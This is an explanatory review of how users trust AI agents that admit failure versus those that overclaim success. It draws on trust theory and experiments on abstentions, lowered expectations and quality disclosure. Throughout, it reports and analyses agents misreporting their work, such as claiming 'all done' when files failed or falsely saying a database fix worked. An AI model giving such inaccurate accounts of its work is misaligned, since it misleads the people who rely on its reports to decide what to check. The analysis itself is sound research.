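# User trust when AI systems admit failure and when they overclaim success

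## What it means to trust a system's report of its own work

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps (editing files, running commands, placing orders) and then writes a short account of what it did. The user seldom watches the steps. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that this account is often a programmer's main record of what changed, and that programmers use it to decide what to accept and what to look into. User trust in these accounts is a topic in psychology as much as in software engineering. It concerns how people react when a system reports that it failed and when they discover that it falsely claimed success.

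Suppose a user asks an agent to update ten files, and it updates eight and fails on two. The agent can report "eight done, two failed" and name the two files, or it can report "all done". The work is the same either way, but the user learns of the failures only from the first report.

An admitted failure is a truthful statement that the system did not complete all or part of the task, such as "Eight done, two failed." An overclaim reports more success, or more certainty, than the work supports, such as "All done" when two files were not updated. An overclaim need not be deliberate. An agent that says "All done" because it wrongly logged those two files as updated is still overclaiming.

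### The possible outcomes

Adding the cases where the agent really did finish all ten files gives five outcomes.

| Outcome | The work | The report | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success report | Ten files updated | "All done" | A success, which any check confirms |
| Admitted failure | Eight updated | "Eight done, two failed" | Two known gaps to fill |
| Undiscovered overclaim | Eight updated | "All done" | The same as a true success report |
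| Discovered overclaim | Eight updated | "All done" | A success at first, later a file that contradicts it |
| False admission of failure | Ten updated | "Eight done, two failed" | The same as an admitted failure, until the user opens the two files |

When an AI system delivers its work, the user receives a report that either claims success or admits failure, but can't tell from the report alone whether it matches the files. A user who rates their satisfaction right away therefore has no reason to mark down an overclaim. Any penalty has to wait until someone checks the files.

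How long that takes depends on how much the user checks. If the two failures could be anywhere among the ten files, opening one file gives a 20% chance of finding a failure. Opening three gives a 53% chance of finding at least one, and opening five gives a 78% chance, but only a 22% chance of finding both.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate to agents, paraphrases a forum post by a user who later discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Yang and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to repair a database that kept throwing missing-table errors. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected. The routine was discarding every chunk of database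 commands because each chunk began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but its claim that the change solved the problem was false.

Some overclaims are less clear-cut. A report can omit the two failures without claiming ten successes, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) counts such omissions as misleading, along with explicit false claims. A report can also be right by luck, for instance if it says a test passed when nobody ran it, but it would have passed. Users will probably never discover most of these lucky claims. Yang and colleagues treat unsupported claims as unfaithful, while noting that a claim without enough evidence is not necessarily false. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they sampled.

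A definition of candor should also account for false admissions of failure. An agent that attached "this may have failed" to every file would never overclaim, but its reports wouldn't help users tell which files had failed.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will serve their goal when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, whether that is accepting the result, checking it, redoing it or no longer delegating. Both ideas go back to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines. Lee and See define trust more strictly, as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the machine. That attitude feeds an intention, which leads to an action if circumstances allow. Later authors often simplify this. For example, *Integrity-based Explanations for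 Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) calls trust a subjective belief and reliance an observable behavior.

People sometimes don't use a system they trust, or use one they distrust. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects the choice. Operators who distrust the controller and feel sure of themselves tend to use manual control, while those unsure of themselves tend to use the automatic controller.

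Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also rely on things they do not much trust, sometimes because they have to. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which used interviews and think-aloud sessions with students, found that they trusted AI answers little but relied on them heavily, and that the reverse was true for human experts. Its explanation is that the students judged the experts to know more but found the AI socially easier to approach. Interviews can show that such a split exists, but not how common it is. Mehrotra and colleagues use the term "inconsistency" for choosing to rely on the party one trusts less.

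In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a paper about people at work, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. A person takes a risk only by acting on that willingness, and in their model people do so only when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. A user whose opinion of an agent hasn't changed might therefore accept its report of "all done" for ten folders of holiday photographs, but open every file when the folders hold tax records.

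### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Mayer and colleagues also give what is still the usual account of why one party trusts another. They name three grounds:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets the other party get something done in a particular domain. It does not automatically carry over to other domains.
- Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Part of the evidence for it is whether the party's actions match their words.
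- Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the truster good, apart from any selfish profit motive.

Each ground can vary independently of the others. Their example is an employee deciding whether to confide in a mentor. A very able mentor with known integrity might have no particular attachment to the employee, and might use a confessed mistake in whatever way helps the company most. A mentor who means well but does not know how the organization works could do the employee real damage.

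In the ten-file case, the two failures bear on the agent's ability, and the words "all done" bear on its integrity because they do not match the work. Benevolence is harder to place because the 1995 definition applies to a party that seems to act with a will of its own. Lee and See caution that automation has no intentions, although it embodies those of its designers and people may read motives into machines that talk. Perhaps the nearest equivalent for an agent is whether the company behind it built it to help the user or to keep the user pleased.

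Lee and See adapt the three grounds to machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Process replaces integrity and means that the algorithms suit the situation and the operator can understand them. This largely leaves out truthfulness. The omission makes sense for a pump controller, which doesn't report on its own work, but it is a gap for an agent that does. Research on robots has brought back something similar to truthfulness. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) describes a scheme that splits trust into a performance side (reliable, capable) and a moral side (sincere, ethical), and whether a system reports its work truthfully would fall under sincerity. How much trust users lose over a false report may well depend on whether they read it as a lack of ability (a competence violation) or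 as dishonesty (an integrity violation).

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See describe overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, which leads to misuse, while trust that falls short leads to disuse. They call this shortfall "distrust", but later authors use the clearer word "undertrust". Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. For undertrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

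If an agent completes eight files in ten, a user who expects ten overtrusts it and one who expects five undertrusts it. A user who expects eight is well calibrated but still does not know which two files are bad. Lee and See use a separate term, functional specificity, for how far a person's trust tracks the particular parts of a system and not only the whole. A report that names the two failed files gives the user that detail, which a report of "all done" leaves out.

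Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, favor a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that definition, a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well but is only complying with it.

### Trust in the work and trust in the report

Mayer and colleagues remark that "Do you trust them?" is an incomplete question until one adds "trust them to do what?" An agent does work for its user and also reports on that work. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can report accurately on a task it left unfinished, or do good work and describe it wrongly. So a user can think an agent is weak and still believe its reports.

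An agent that reliably reports its failures can save a user more time than a stronger agent that always claims success. For a rough calculation, suppose the user needs all ten files right, and let *d* be the time it takes to redo a file by hand and *c* the time it takes to check one. If the agent reports "eight done, two failed" and the user believes it, the user spends 2*d*. If it reports "all done" and the user does not believe it, the user spends 10*c* + 2*d*. Now suppose a much weaker agent finishes only five files but reliably names the other five, while a strong one finishes nine and always reports "all done". The user spends 5*d* with the weak agent and 10*c* + *d* with the strong one, so the weak agent saves time whenever checking a file takes more than 40% of the time needed to redo it. This assumes that the user already believes the weak agent's reports without checking them, and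 the user needs some basis for that belief.

Some evaluations of agents already score trust separately from task completion. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), for example, counts it against trust when an agent reports placing an order that does not exist. But its "trust rate" measures how the agent behaves with a simulated user, not what any actual person came to believe.

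There is indirect evidence that people can distinguish between trusting a system's work and trusting its reports of that work. Lee and See cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently of it. An agent's work and its reports are not independent in this way, since the same model produces both, and a false report may just mean that the agent is bad at checking its own results. The distinction is logically sound, but the controller experiments do not establish that ordinary users make it.

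### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on a system. But the review warns that neither a high nor a low score shows good judgment. Rezaei Khavas adds that participants may give the answers they think the experimenter wants, that they tend to claim more trust in hypothetical situations than they act on when something is at stake, and that a single questionnaire at the end misses earlier changes in trust.

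For reliance, researchers watch what people do:

- Acceptance: whether the person follows the advice or uses the result as delivered.
- Checking and intervention: how often the person inspects the work or takes over. Mayer and colleagues would score monitoring in reverse, more of it meaning less willingness to run a risk.
- Continued delegation: whether the person gives the next task to the same system, a different one, or nobody.

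These measures avoid biased answers but need interpretation. A user who opens all ten files may doubt the agent's skill, doubt its report, or be checking only because a mistake would have serious consequences. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to ask users separately how many files they think the agent can manage and how many of the files marked "done" they think are done.

Behavioral measures are also less common than self-report. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of trust in humanlike agents, 46 studies relied on self-report alone and seven used observed behavior. If other areas are similar, researchers know far more about the trust people report than about how they act on it.

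### The short-run cost of candor and its long-run return

The short-run question is whether users rate an agent lower, or stop using it, when it reports two failures instead of claiming ten successes. The long-run question is whether accurate reports help users to learn when they can skip checking the work, to redo what needs redoing, and to keep delegating.

An agent that admits failure could lose a user before its accuracy earns their trust. Lee and See describe trust and use as a closed loop, in which people seldom use a machine they do not trust, and without using it they learn little about what it can do. A user who gives up the first time the agent reports that two files failed never finds out that its reports were accurate. For a while, the loop favors an agent that overclaims, because people monitor automation less often once they trust it highly, and the fewer files they open, the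 longer the two bad ones stay hidden.

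## Stating limits before the task begins

An agent can also be candid before it starts, for example by telling the user that it usually gets about eight files in ten right. A user who hears this and later finds two bad files has less reason to feel let down and so to give up on the agent. But the warning might also persuade the user not to try the agent at all.

### Expectation disconfirmation

The idea that a modest forecast makes users react less badly to a later failure comes from expectation disconfirmation, a consumer research theory that people judge a product partly by comparing it with what they expected. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to robots, where a failure after high expectations should lower satisfaction and trust. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review,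 found that unmet expectations easily led users to distrust AI systems, grow frustrated with them or stop using them.

In its simplest form, the theory is:

satisfaction = *a* × performance + *b* × (performance − expectation)

Here *a* is the weight people give to how well the system did, and *b* is the weight they give to the surprise. To illustrate with invented weights, let *a* be 1 and *b* be 0.5, and measure performance and expectation in files out of ten. The agent completes eight files in every case.

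| Forecast | Calculation | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten files | 8 + 0.5 × (8 − 10) | 7 |
| Eight files | 8 + 0.5 × (8 − 8) | 8 |
| Five files | 8 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) | 9.5 |

The accurate forecast leads to higher satisfaction than the inflated one, but the forecast of five leads to the highest. Under this formula, lower forecasts raise satisfaction whether or not they are honest, so a company that cared only about satisfaction after use would have its agent promise almost nothing.

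"Performance" in the formula also has to mean performance as the user perceives it. If the agent forecasts eight files, completes eight and reports "all done", a user who believes the report will score it at 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 11. A modest forecast followed by an overclaim therefore produces the most satisfied user, at least until someone opens the files and finds that some are unfinished.

A competing account, assimilation theory, holds that people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected, so *b* is effectively negative and a modest forecast makes the same work look worse. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) describe this theory in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* and cite an earlier study in which people rated an interactive system higher if they had seen a positive review of it before using it.

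### Three experiments on lowering expectations

In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) gave 24 people either high or low expectations of one of two robot pets, Pleo or AIBO. The people with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent. Paepcke and Takayama had predicted the opposite, based on research on self-fulfilling prophecies and confirmation bias. The result counts against assimilation, but the evidence is weak because there were only 12 people at each level of expectation.

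Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, ran a larger test with an email assistant that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. People in pretests expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint users. They built two versions that each made ten mistakes in 20 emails. One wrongly highlighted eight sentences and missed two meeting requests, while the other wrongly highlighted two and missed eight.

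Before using the assistant, some participants saw one of three preparations:

- a gauge stating that the assistant was 50% accurate
- four example sentences with the assistant's decision on each
- a slider for choosing between more detections and fewer

After 20 emails, people thought the version with false alarms was about 71% accurate and the version that missed meetings about 58% accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest the estimates differed because a user can ignore a wrong highlight but has to find and schedule a missed meeting by hand.

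Preparation helped only with the version that missed meetings. People who had seen one of the preparations rated their acceptance of that version at 5.23 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.56 among those who had seen none. Satisfaction averaged 4.43 and 3.86. With the false-alarm version, preparation made no significant difference to either measure. This fits the formula, because users who think a system performed about as well as they expected have little disappointment for preparation to reduce. But preparation had no significant effect on acceptance when the two versions were combined. The benefit appeared only when Kocielnik and colleagues analyzed them separately, and just 23 people had used the version that missed meetings without any preparation.

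Preparation made people more content with a poor assistant, but it didn't help them work around its mistakes. It didn't change how accurately they handled the emails or how long they took.

Khadpe and colleagues varied only the description of an agent. Participants planned a trip by text chat with what they thought was an AI system, but trained customer-support workers typed the replies. Before the chat, participants read that the "bot" was modeled after a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". A control group got no description. The workers did not know which description a participant had seen.

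People who had read one of the two low-competence descriptions were more willing to keep using the agent than people who had read a high-competence description. Their intention to adopt it averaged 4.25 on a five-point scale, against 3.42. They were also more willing to cooperate with it (4.39 against 3.69). In a second study with five descriptions, intention to adopt fell steadily as the described competence rose, from 4.42 for the toddler to 3.35 for the professional, though most of the benefit came from the toddler description.

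These results support contrast over assimilation, but they provide little evidence about failure. The agent performed at human level, so it exceeded nearly everyone's expectations. In the high-competence groups, average usability ratings rose from 3.10 before use to 3.58 after, while in the low-competence groups they rose from 2.41 to 4.02. The experiment mainly compared a small pleasant surprise with a large one, and Khadpe and colleagues leave the case where the agent fails at its task to future work. "Toddler" was also a false description of a competent human, so the study shows the benefit of underselling an agent rather than of being candid about it. Of the three experiments, only the one with the email assistant gave some users a true accuracy figure for a system that performed badly.

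Yadollahi and colleagues did study failure. Participants watched a two- to three-minute video of a robot working in a restaurant, either flawlessly or badly, and then a second video of the same robot failing in a museum. In half of the museum videos, the robot apologized and briefly explained each failure. The explanations improved people's view of Furhat, a robot with an expressive projected face, especially among those with low expectations, but did little for Pepper, a humanoid robot with a static face. Low expectations may make people more receptive to an honest account of a failure, but the effect did not carry over to Pepper. Participants also only watched the robots and had no task of their own at stake.

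### The cost of a modest forecast

A forecast can soften a failure only for people who go on to use the system. In a third study, Khadpe and colleagues showed 80 new people the descriptions without letting them use the agent. Willingness to try it averaged 1.5 out of five for the low-competence descriptions, which had made users happiest, and 2.95 for the high-competence ones.

To continue the invented example, suppose 100 people hear each forecast, and 60 try the agent when it forecasts ten files but only 40 when it forecasts eight. With satisfaction of 7 per user for the inflated forecast and 8 for the accurate one, total satisfaction is 60 × 7 = 420 and 40 × 8 = 320. A company that counts users has a reason to inflate the forecast even if each user ends up less satisfied.

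Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers could attract people with a high-competence description and then lower expectations once the conversation begins, for instance by having the agent mention that it is still learning. They didn't test this. People would also decide whether to try the agent based on the less accurate description, which defeats much of the purpose of stating limits beforehand.

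### Disclosing the quality of AI systems

Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a warning helps people make better decisions. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on decisions more directly in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. The title refers to the economic concept of a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones before paying.

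In their experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Participants learned after each decision whether it was correct, and they earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, for each correct one.

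Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score. This was partial disclosure, because a low score always meant a lemon but a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. Another group of 30 people, with nine lemons in the pool, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

Partial disclosure had no significant effect on how often people delegated. It changed which systems they delegated to, because people could rule out the ones with low scores. The value of doing so follows from the design of the experiment:

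| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a system with a high score is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% |
| Six | 45% | 65% |
| Nine | 23% | 34% |

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. With six lemons, delegating is therefore better than deciding alone only when people have the score. With nine, even a system with a high score is usually a lemon, so people would do better to decide for themselves.

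Earnings followed this pattern. Over each set of ten decisions, partial disclosure increased earnings by about 36 coins with three lemons and 24 with six, or roughly one more correct decision in ten. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, which was not statistically significant. People in that condition still delegated too much and were less effective at using the scores to avoid lemons.

Experience did little to make up for the lack of disclosure. Without scores, people overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates barely improved over the 30 decisions. Learning was hard by design, because the pool changed after every decision and nobody could stick with a system that had worked. Someone who uses the same agent every day may learn faster.

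Even with full disclosure, people who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it, which cost them 147 coins on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, or lingering distrust as possible reasons, but the experiment can't show which of these explain the result.

### What a general warning leaves out

The disclosure experiment gave people ten systems to choose from. A user with a single agent can't switch to a better one, but can still use an accurate forecast to decide whether to delegate at all. In the ten-file task, suppose checking a file takes time *c* and redoing one takes *d*. If the agent gets a share *p* of the files right and the user has to check them all, delegating takes 10*c* + 10(1 − *p*)*d*, while doing everything by hand takes 10*d*. Delegating saves time only if *c* is less than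 *p* × *d*, so checking a file has to take less than 80% of the time needed to redo it if the agent gets 80% right, and less than half if it gets 50% right.

A forecast of the failure rate can help the user decide whether to delegate, but it doesn't help them find the bad files. A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" helps with neither, because it gives no failure rate and appears beside good and bad outputs alike. Uncertainty attached to a particular answer could at least help the user see where to look.

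Users may also pay little attention to such notices. In the first of two studies by Kocielnik and colleagues, 23% of participants failed a question about what they had seen on the previous page. Those who passed still expected the assistant to be about 68% accurate after seeing a gauge that put its accuracy at 50%, compared with about 79% among people who had not seen the gauge. The participants were paid and the page was made for the purpose, so a fixed line of small print under a chat window probably does worse, though the study did not test one.

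Even a warning that lowers expectations may not make people check more. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) started from the assumption that people correct a robot less when they trust it more, but found strong evidence for the opposite. It suggests that people step in at the first sign of trouble from a highly competent robot, but give a weak one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. If users treat agents the same way, such a warning could make them more tolerant of errors without making them more careful. However, this explanation came after the results, and correcting a robot while it moves is different from opening a finished file to check it.

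A specific limit is more useful than a general one. If two of ten files are password-protected, an agent that names them at the start tells the user which files will fail and what to do about them. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, tested something similar with a robot guide that couldn't operate a lift. In a video study with 364 people, some heard the robot only ask its companion to press the button, while others also heard it explain that it couldn't reach. Those who heard the limitation found it much clearer when and how to help, liked the robot more, and were slightly more willing to use it (4.57 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale). Their trust in the robot did not change. Some of the added lines were also friendlier, such as "good thing you're here to do that for me", so the friendly tone may have contributed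 as much to the extra liking as the stated limitation did.

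## What admitting failure costs in immediate satisfaction

Warnings prepare users for failure in general, but an agent also has to report on the job it has just done. If it reports "eight done, two failed", the user gets bad news that "all done" would have hidden, and is likely to be less satisfied at that moment. The closest measurement of this drop comes from question answering. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people's satisfaction with correct answers, false answers and abstentions, in which the system says it cannot answer.

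### Correct answers, false answers and abstentions

In the experiment, 599 participants in the United States each saw 18 questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, with an AI system's response to each one. The researchers produced the false answers, or hallucinations, by having two language models change important details in a correct answer while keeping it believable, so each false answer was an overclaim.

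An abstention read "I'm unable to answer that question." Some participants also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

One group saw nine correct answers, nine false ones and no abstentions. Two groups saw eight correct answers, eight false ones and two abstentions, and another two saw seven correct answers, seven false ones and four abstentions. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response on a scale from 1 to 5.

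| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | none shown |
| Two abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two abstentions, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four abstentions, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

False answers scored 0.7 to 0.8 points below correct ones, while abstentions without a reason scored about 1.8 points below false answers. On this measure, a system that guessed whenever it didn't know would do better than one that abstained without giving a reason, even if every guess were wrong. Nahar and colleagues point out that companies use people's preferences to train language models, so ratings like these could teach a model to guess.

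Abstaining seems to lower satisfaction less when measured over a whole session. Satisfaction across all 18 responses averaged 3.38 in the group that saw no abstentions and 3.21 in the group that saw two abstentions with a reason. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). Weighting the averages in the table by the number of each kind of response gives about 3.13 for two abstentions without a reason and 2.91 for four.

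These figures slightly overstate how much satisfaction drops when a system abstains only in place of false answers, because half of the abstentions replaced correct ones. If both explained abstentions had replaced false answers, the session average would have dropped by about 0.12 instead of 0.16.

### What the participants knew

The researchers did not tell participants which answers were false, and even the debriefing corrected only one sample question. Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and that of false answers at about 3.1, so they noticed some difference. But 3.1 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so on average they found the false answers fairly believable.

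The experiment therefore compares abstentions with overclaims that people had not discovered, though they may have suspected some. It does not show that people prefer an answer they know to be false to no answer.

An abstention also differs from an admitted failure. An agent that reports "eight files done, two failed" has attempted the whole job and delivers eight usable files, while an abstention delivers nothing. The explanation closest to a report on attempted work was that the system had found conflicting information, which at least implies that it had looked.

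The choice of questions may have made abstentions seem worse than they would elsewhere. Every question had a known answer, and a system that can't say whether tap water is safe to drink may look less capable than an agent that can't open a locked file. The rating scale may have had a similar effect, because people rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer" and an abstention contains no answer. This might explain why abstentions without a reason scored close to the minimum of 1 whether there were two of them or four.

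However, participants had not asked the questions themselves and had no use for the answers. Someone who needs an answer for work may be more annoyed when the system declines to answer.

The session average may be a better guide than the rating of a single abstention to how users would rate a report of "eight done, two failed", because both cover mostly completed work with a few gaps. It is still a rough guide, because participants rated each response separately, and a user who rates an agent's whole report at once might focus on the two failures.

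### When explanations help

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with abstentions by 0.68 points when there were two abstentions. With four, the gain was only 0.18 points and not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional abstention more acceptable but can't make up for frequent ones.

Repetition could also explain the difference. The system had only two stock reasons, so people who saw two abstentions read each reason once, while people who saw four read each twice. A reason may lose its effect once it sounds formulaic. An agent that names a different obstacle for each failed file might avoid this, but the experiment did not test specific reasons.

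In an earlier study, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) examined how people react when a language model denies a request because of a technical limit or a company policy. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, people found brief denials without a justification more frustrating and less useful than more informative ones.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate 3,840 responses. Participants rated refusals with a reason higher than refusals without one, especially for transparency, but still preferred a full answer to either.

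Zheng and colleagues tested only refusals on safety grounds, which limits what their results can show about admitted failure. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a workshop paper on how language models refuse, separates refusals where the model is unable to do something from those where it should not. Someone who hears "I shouldn't help with that" may feel accused of bad intentions, and an explanation may help by softening the accusation. Users probably prefer to be given a reason for both kinds of refusal, but the size of the effect may differ for a message like "I couldn't open the file", which doesn't accuse them of anything.

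The same limit applies to the best evidence on whether refusals drive people away. A language model may refuse a request one time and answer a nearly identical one another time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users sent another message after each outcome, looking only at requests with some sign of risky content. He had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of a model and a set of chat logs. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he found no clear effect.

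Continuing a conversation is also an imperfect sign of satisfaction, because a user may send another message when the first response failed. Kireyev attributes one positive estimate to persistent users retrying their requests.

### Uncertain advice and uncertain advisers

An agent can also admit that it doesn't know whether its work succeeded, and research on human judgment suggests that the wording affects how people take it. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. People rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was more likely than another.

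Chicago Booth's research summary *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that most participants who had to choose between two advisers leaned toward the one whose advice included uncertainty. But people disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added the word "probably".

Later studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested confidence intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Participants chose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, they were more likely to choose the adviser's when it came with an interval, although not every difference was statistically significant.

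People seem to object more to an adviser who lacks confidence than to uncertainty in the advice itself. A forecast of "between 40 and 60" gives the listener information about the event, whereas "I'm not sure" describes only the adviser.

If the same holds for agents, users should be less satisfied immediately after reading "I'm not sure I got everything" than after reading "eight files are updated, and these two failed", even though the second report contains more bad news.

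Applying these results to agents involves some guesswork. A forecast concerns an event that nobody can know yet, so an honest adviser has to be uncertain. An agent that was asked to update a file can often open it and check whether the change was made. Users might excuse uncertainty about the future but see uncertainty about finished work as carelessness.

### Satisfaction, competence and liking

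Satisfaction is the user's judgment of how well a response or piece of work served them. Perceived competence is their estimate of what the system can do, including on other tasks, and liking is how they feel about the system. A user might be annoyed that an agent couldn't process two files but still think it competent, perhaps because the files were locked. A user might also like an agent for being frank but give the next job to a better one.

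In the study by Nahar and colleagues, participants also disliked each abstention, but two to four abstentions had at most a small effect on the system's average rating. After the 18 questions, participants rated the system on 12 qualities, including how likable, competent, trustworthy and useful it was, and on whether they intended to use it again. The averages did not differ significantly between the five groups. The system that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher than the others on a five-point scale, and the data are compatible with anything from a 0.10-point disadvantage to a 0.28-point advantage.

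That rating combined all 13 items into a single score, so a small gain in liking could have masked a small loss in perceived competence. However, people who rated the system highly on one item generally rated it highly on the others, so they may not have distinguished much between the qualities.

Participants whose system sometimes abstained also did not rate the answers it gave as more accurate, or think the system was more confident in them, than participants whose system never abstained. Yet if a system abstains when it doesn't know, the answers it does give should be more reliable.

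They were right not to, because half of the answers were false in every group, so the abstentions had not removed false answers more often than correct ones. An AI system that abstained mainly when it would have been wrong might earn credit for caution, but only if users could see that its other answers were better.

*Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report, describes a study by Mirnig and colleagues (2017) in which participants liked a robot programmed to behave faultily significantly better than one that interacted flawlessly. People in videos of robot errors also often smiled when something went wrong, according to the report.

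The kind of mistake may have contributed to this result. The review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* lists Mirnig and colleagues' work under both technical failures and breaches of social norms. People might find a robot's social blunder charming but not a corrupted spreadsheet.

People can also like a faulty robot but trust it less. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* cites research in which people had less trust in the reliability of a robot that had made errors, and notes that failures can make people less willing to use a robot again. Mirnig and colleagues compared a faulty robot with a flawless one. Their results show that mistakes don't always make a robot less likable, but not that admitting mistakes makes it more likable than hiding them.

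### Three sources of the cost

An agent's report that it updated eight of ten files and failed on the other two can lower the user's satisfaction for three reasons. The user still has two files to update, the job they hoped was finished is still open, and the agent looks less capable than if it had updated all ten.

The two files need updating whatever the agent reports, so admitting the failure doesn't create the extra work. It does make the user feel less finished and think less of the agent's ability than if they had believed "all done."

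A satisfaction rating taken right after the report combines the effects of the extra work, the lack of closure and the user's lower view of the agent's ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user rates a complete success at 5. An admitted failure lowers the rating by 1 point for the extra work and by 0.5 for each of the other two effects, to 3. If the agent overclaims and the user believes it, the rating stays at 5. Only 1 point of this 2-point difference is due to the admission, because the overclaiming agent's user will also have to do the extra work, but after the survey has ended.

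Nahar and colleagues' results hint at how much each source contributes. Their participants had no use for the answers, so an abstention left them with no real extra work, but they still rated abstentions very low. This could mean that the lack of an answer bothers people even when they don't need one, or simply that the participants had nothing to rate.

The researchers measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, which is the desire for definite answers and the dislike of ambiguity, using six items such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." The gap in satisfaction between answers and abstentions was about the same for people with a low need for closure (1.96 points) and people with a high one (1.93 points). If abstentions scored badly because they leave a question open, the gap should have been larger for people with a high need for closure.

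Need for closure did affect ratings of the system as a whole. People one standard deviation above the average rated the system that never abstained at 3.64 and the systems that abstained at about 3.23. People one standard deviation below the average rated the system that never abstained lower, at 3.06 compared with about 3.30, though this difference was not statistically significant. The groups may therefore have shown no overall difference because opposite reactions from different people cancelled out.

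People with a high need for closure also saw a smaller difference in accuracy between correct and false answers (0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need). The users who most favor a system that always answers may be among the least able to tell when its answers are wrong.

Abstentions in this experiment did not significantly reduce participants' ratings of the system or the perceived accuracy of its other answers. Asked afterward about AI refusals in general, participants were close to neutral on whether a refusal is a sign of failure (2.99 out of 5) and only slightly more inclined to question a system's reliability because of one (3.25). But some admissions do lower people's opinion of the speaker, as Gaertig and Simmons found when advisers who were "not sure" received lower ratings.

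The effect of explanations also suggests that satisfaction doesn't depend only on the system's ability. Giving a reason for an occasional abstention made people more satisfied with it, but didn't significantly change how confident they thought the system was. The reason may have helped because it at least told people why they got no answer.

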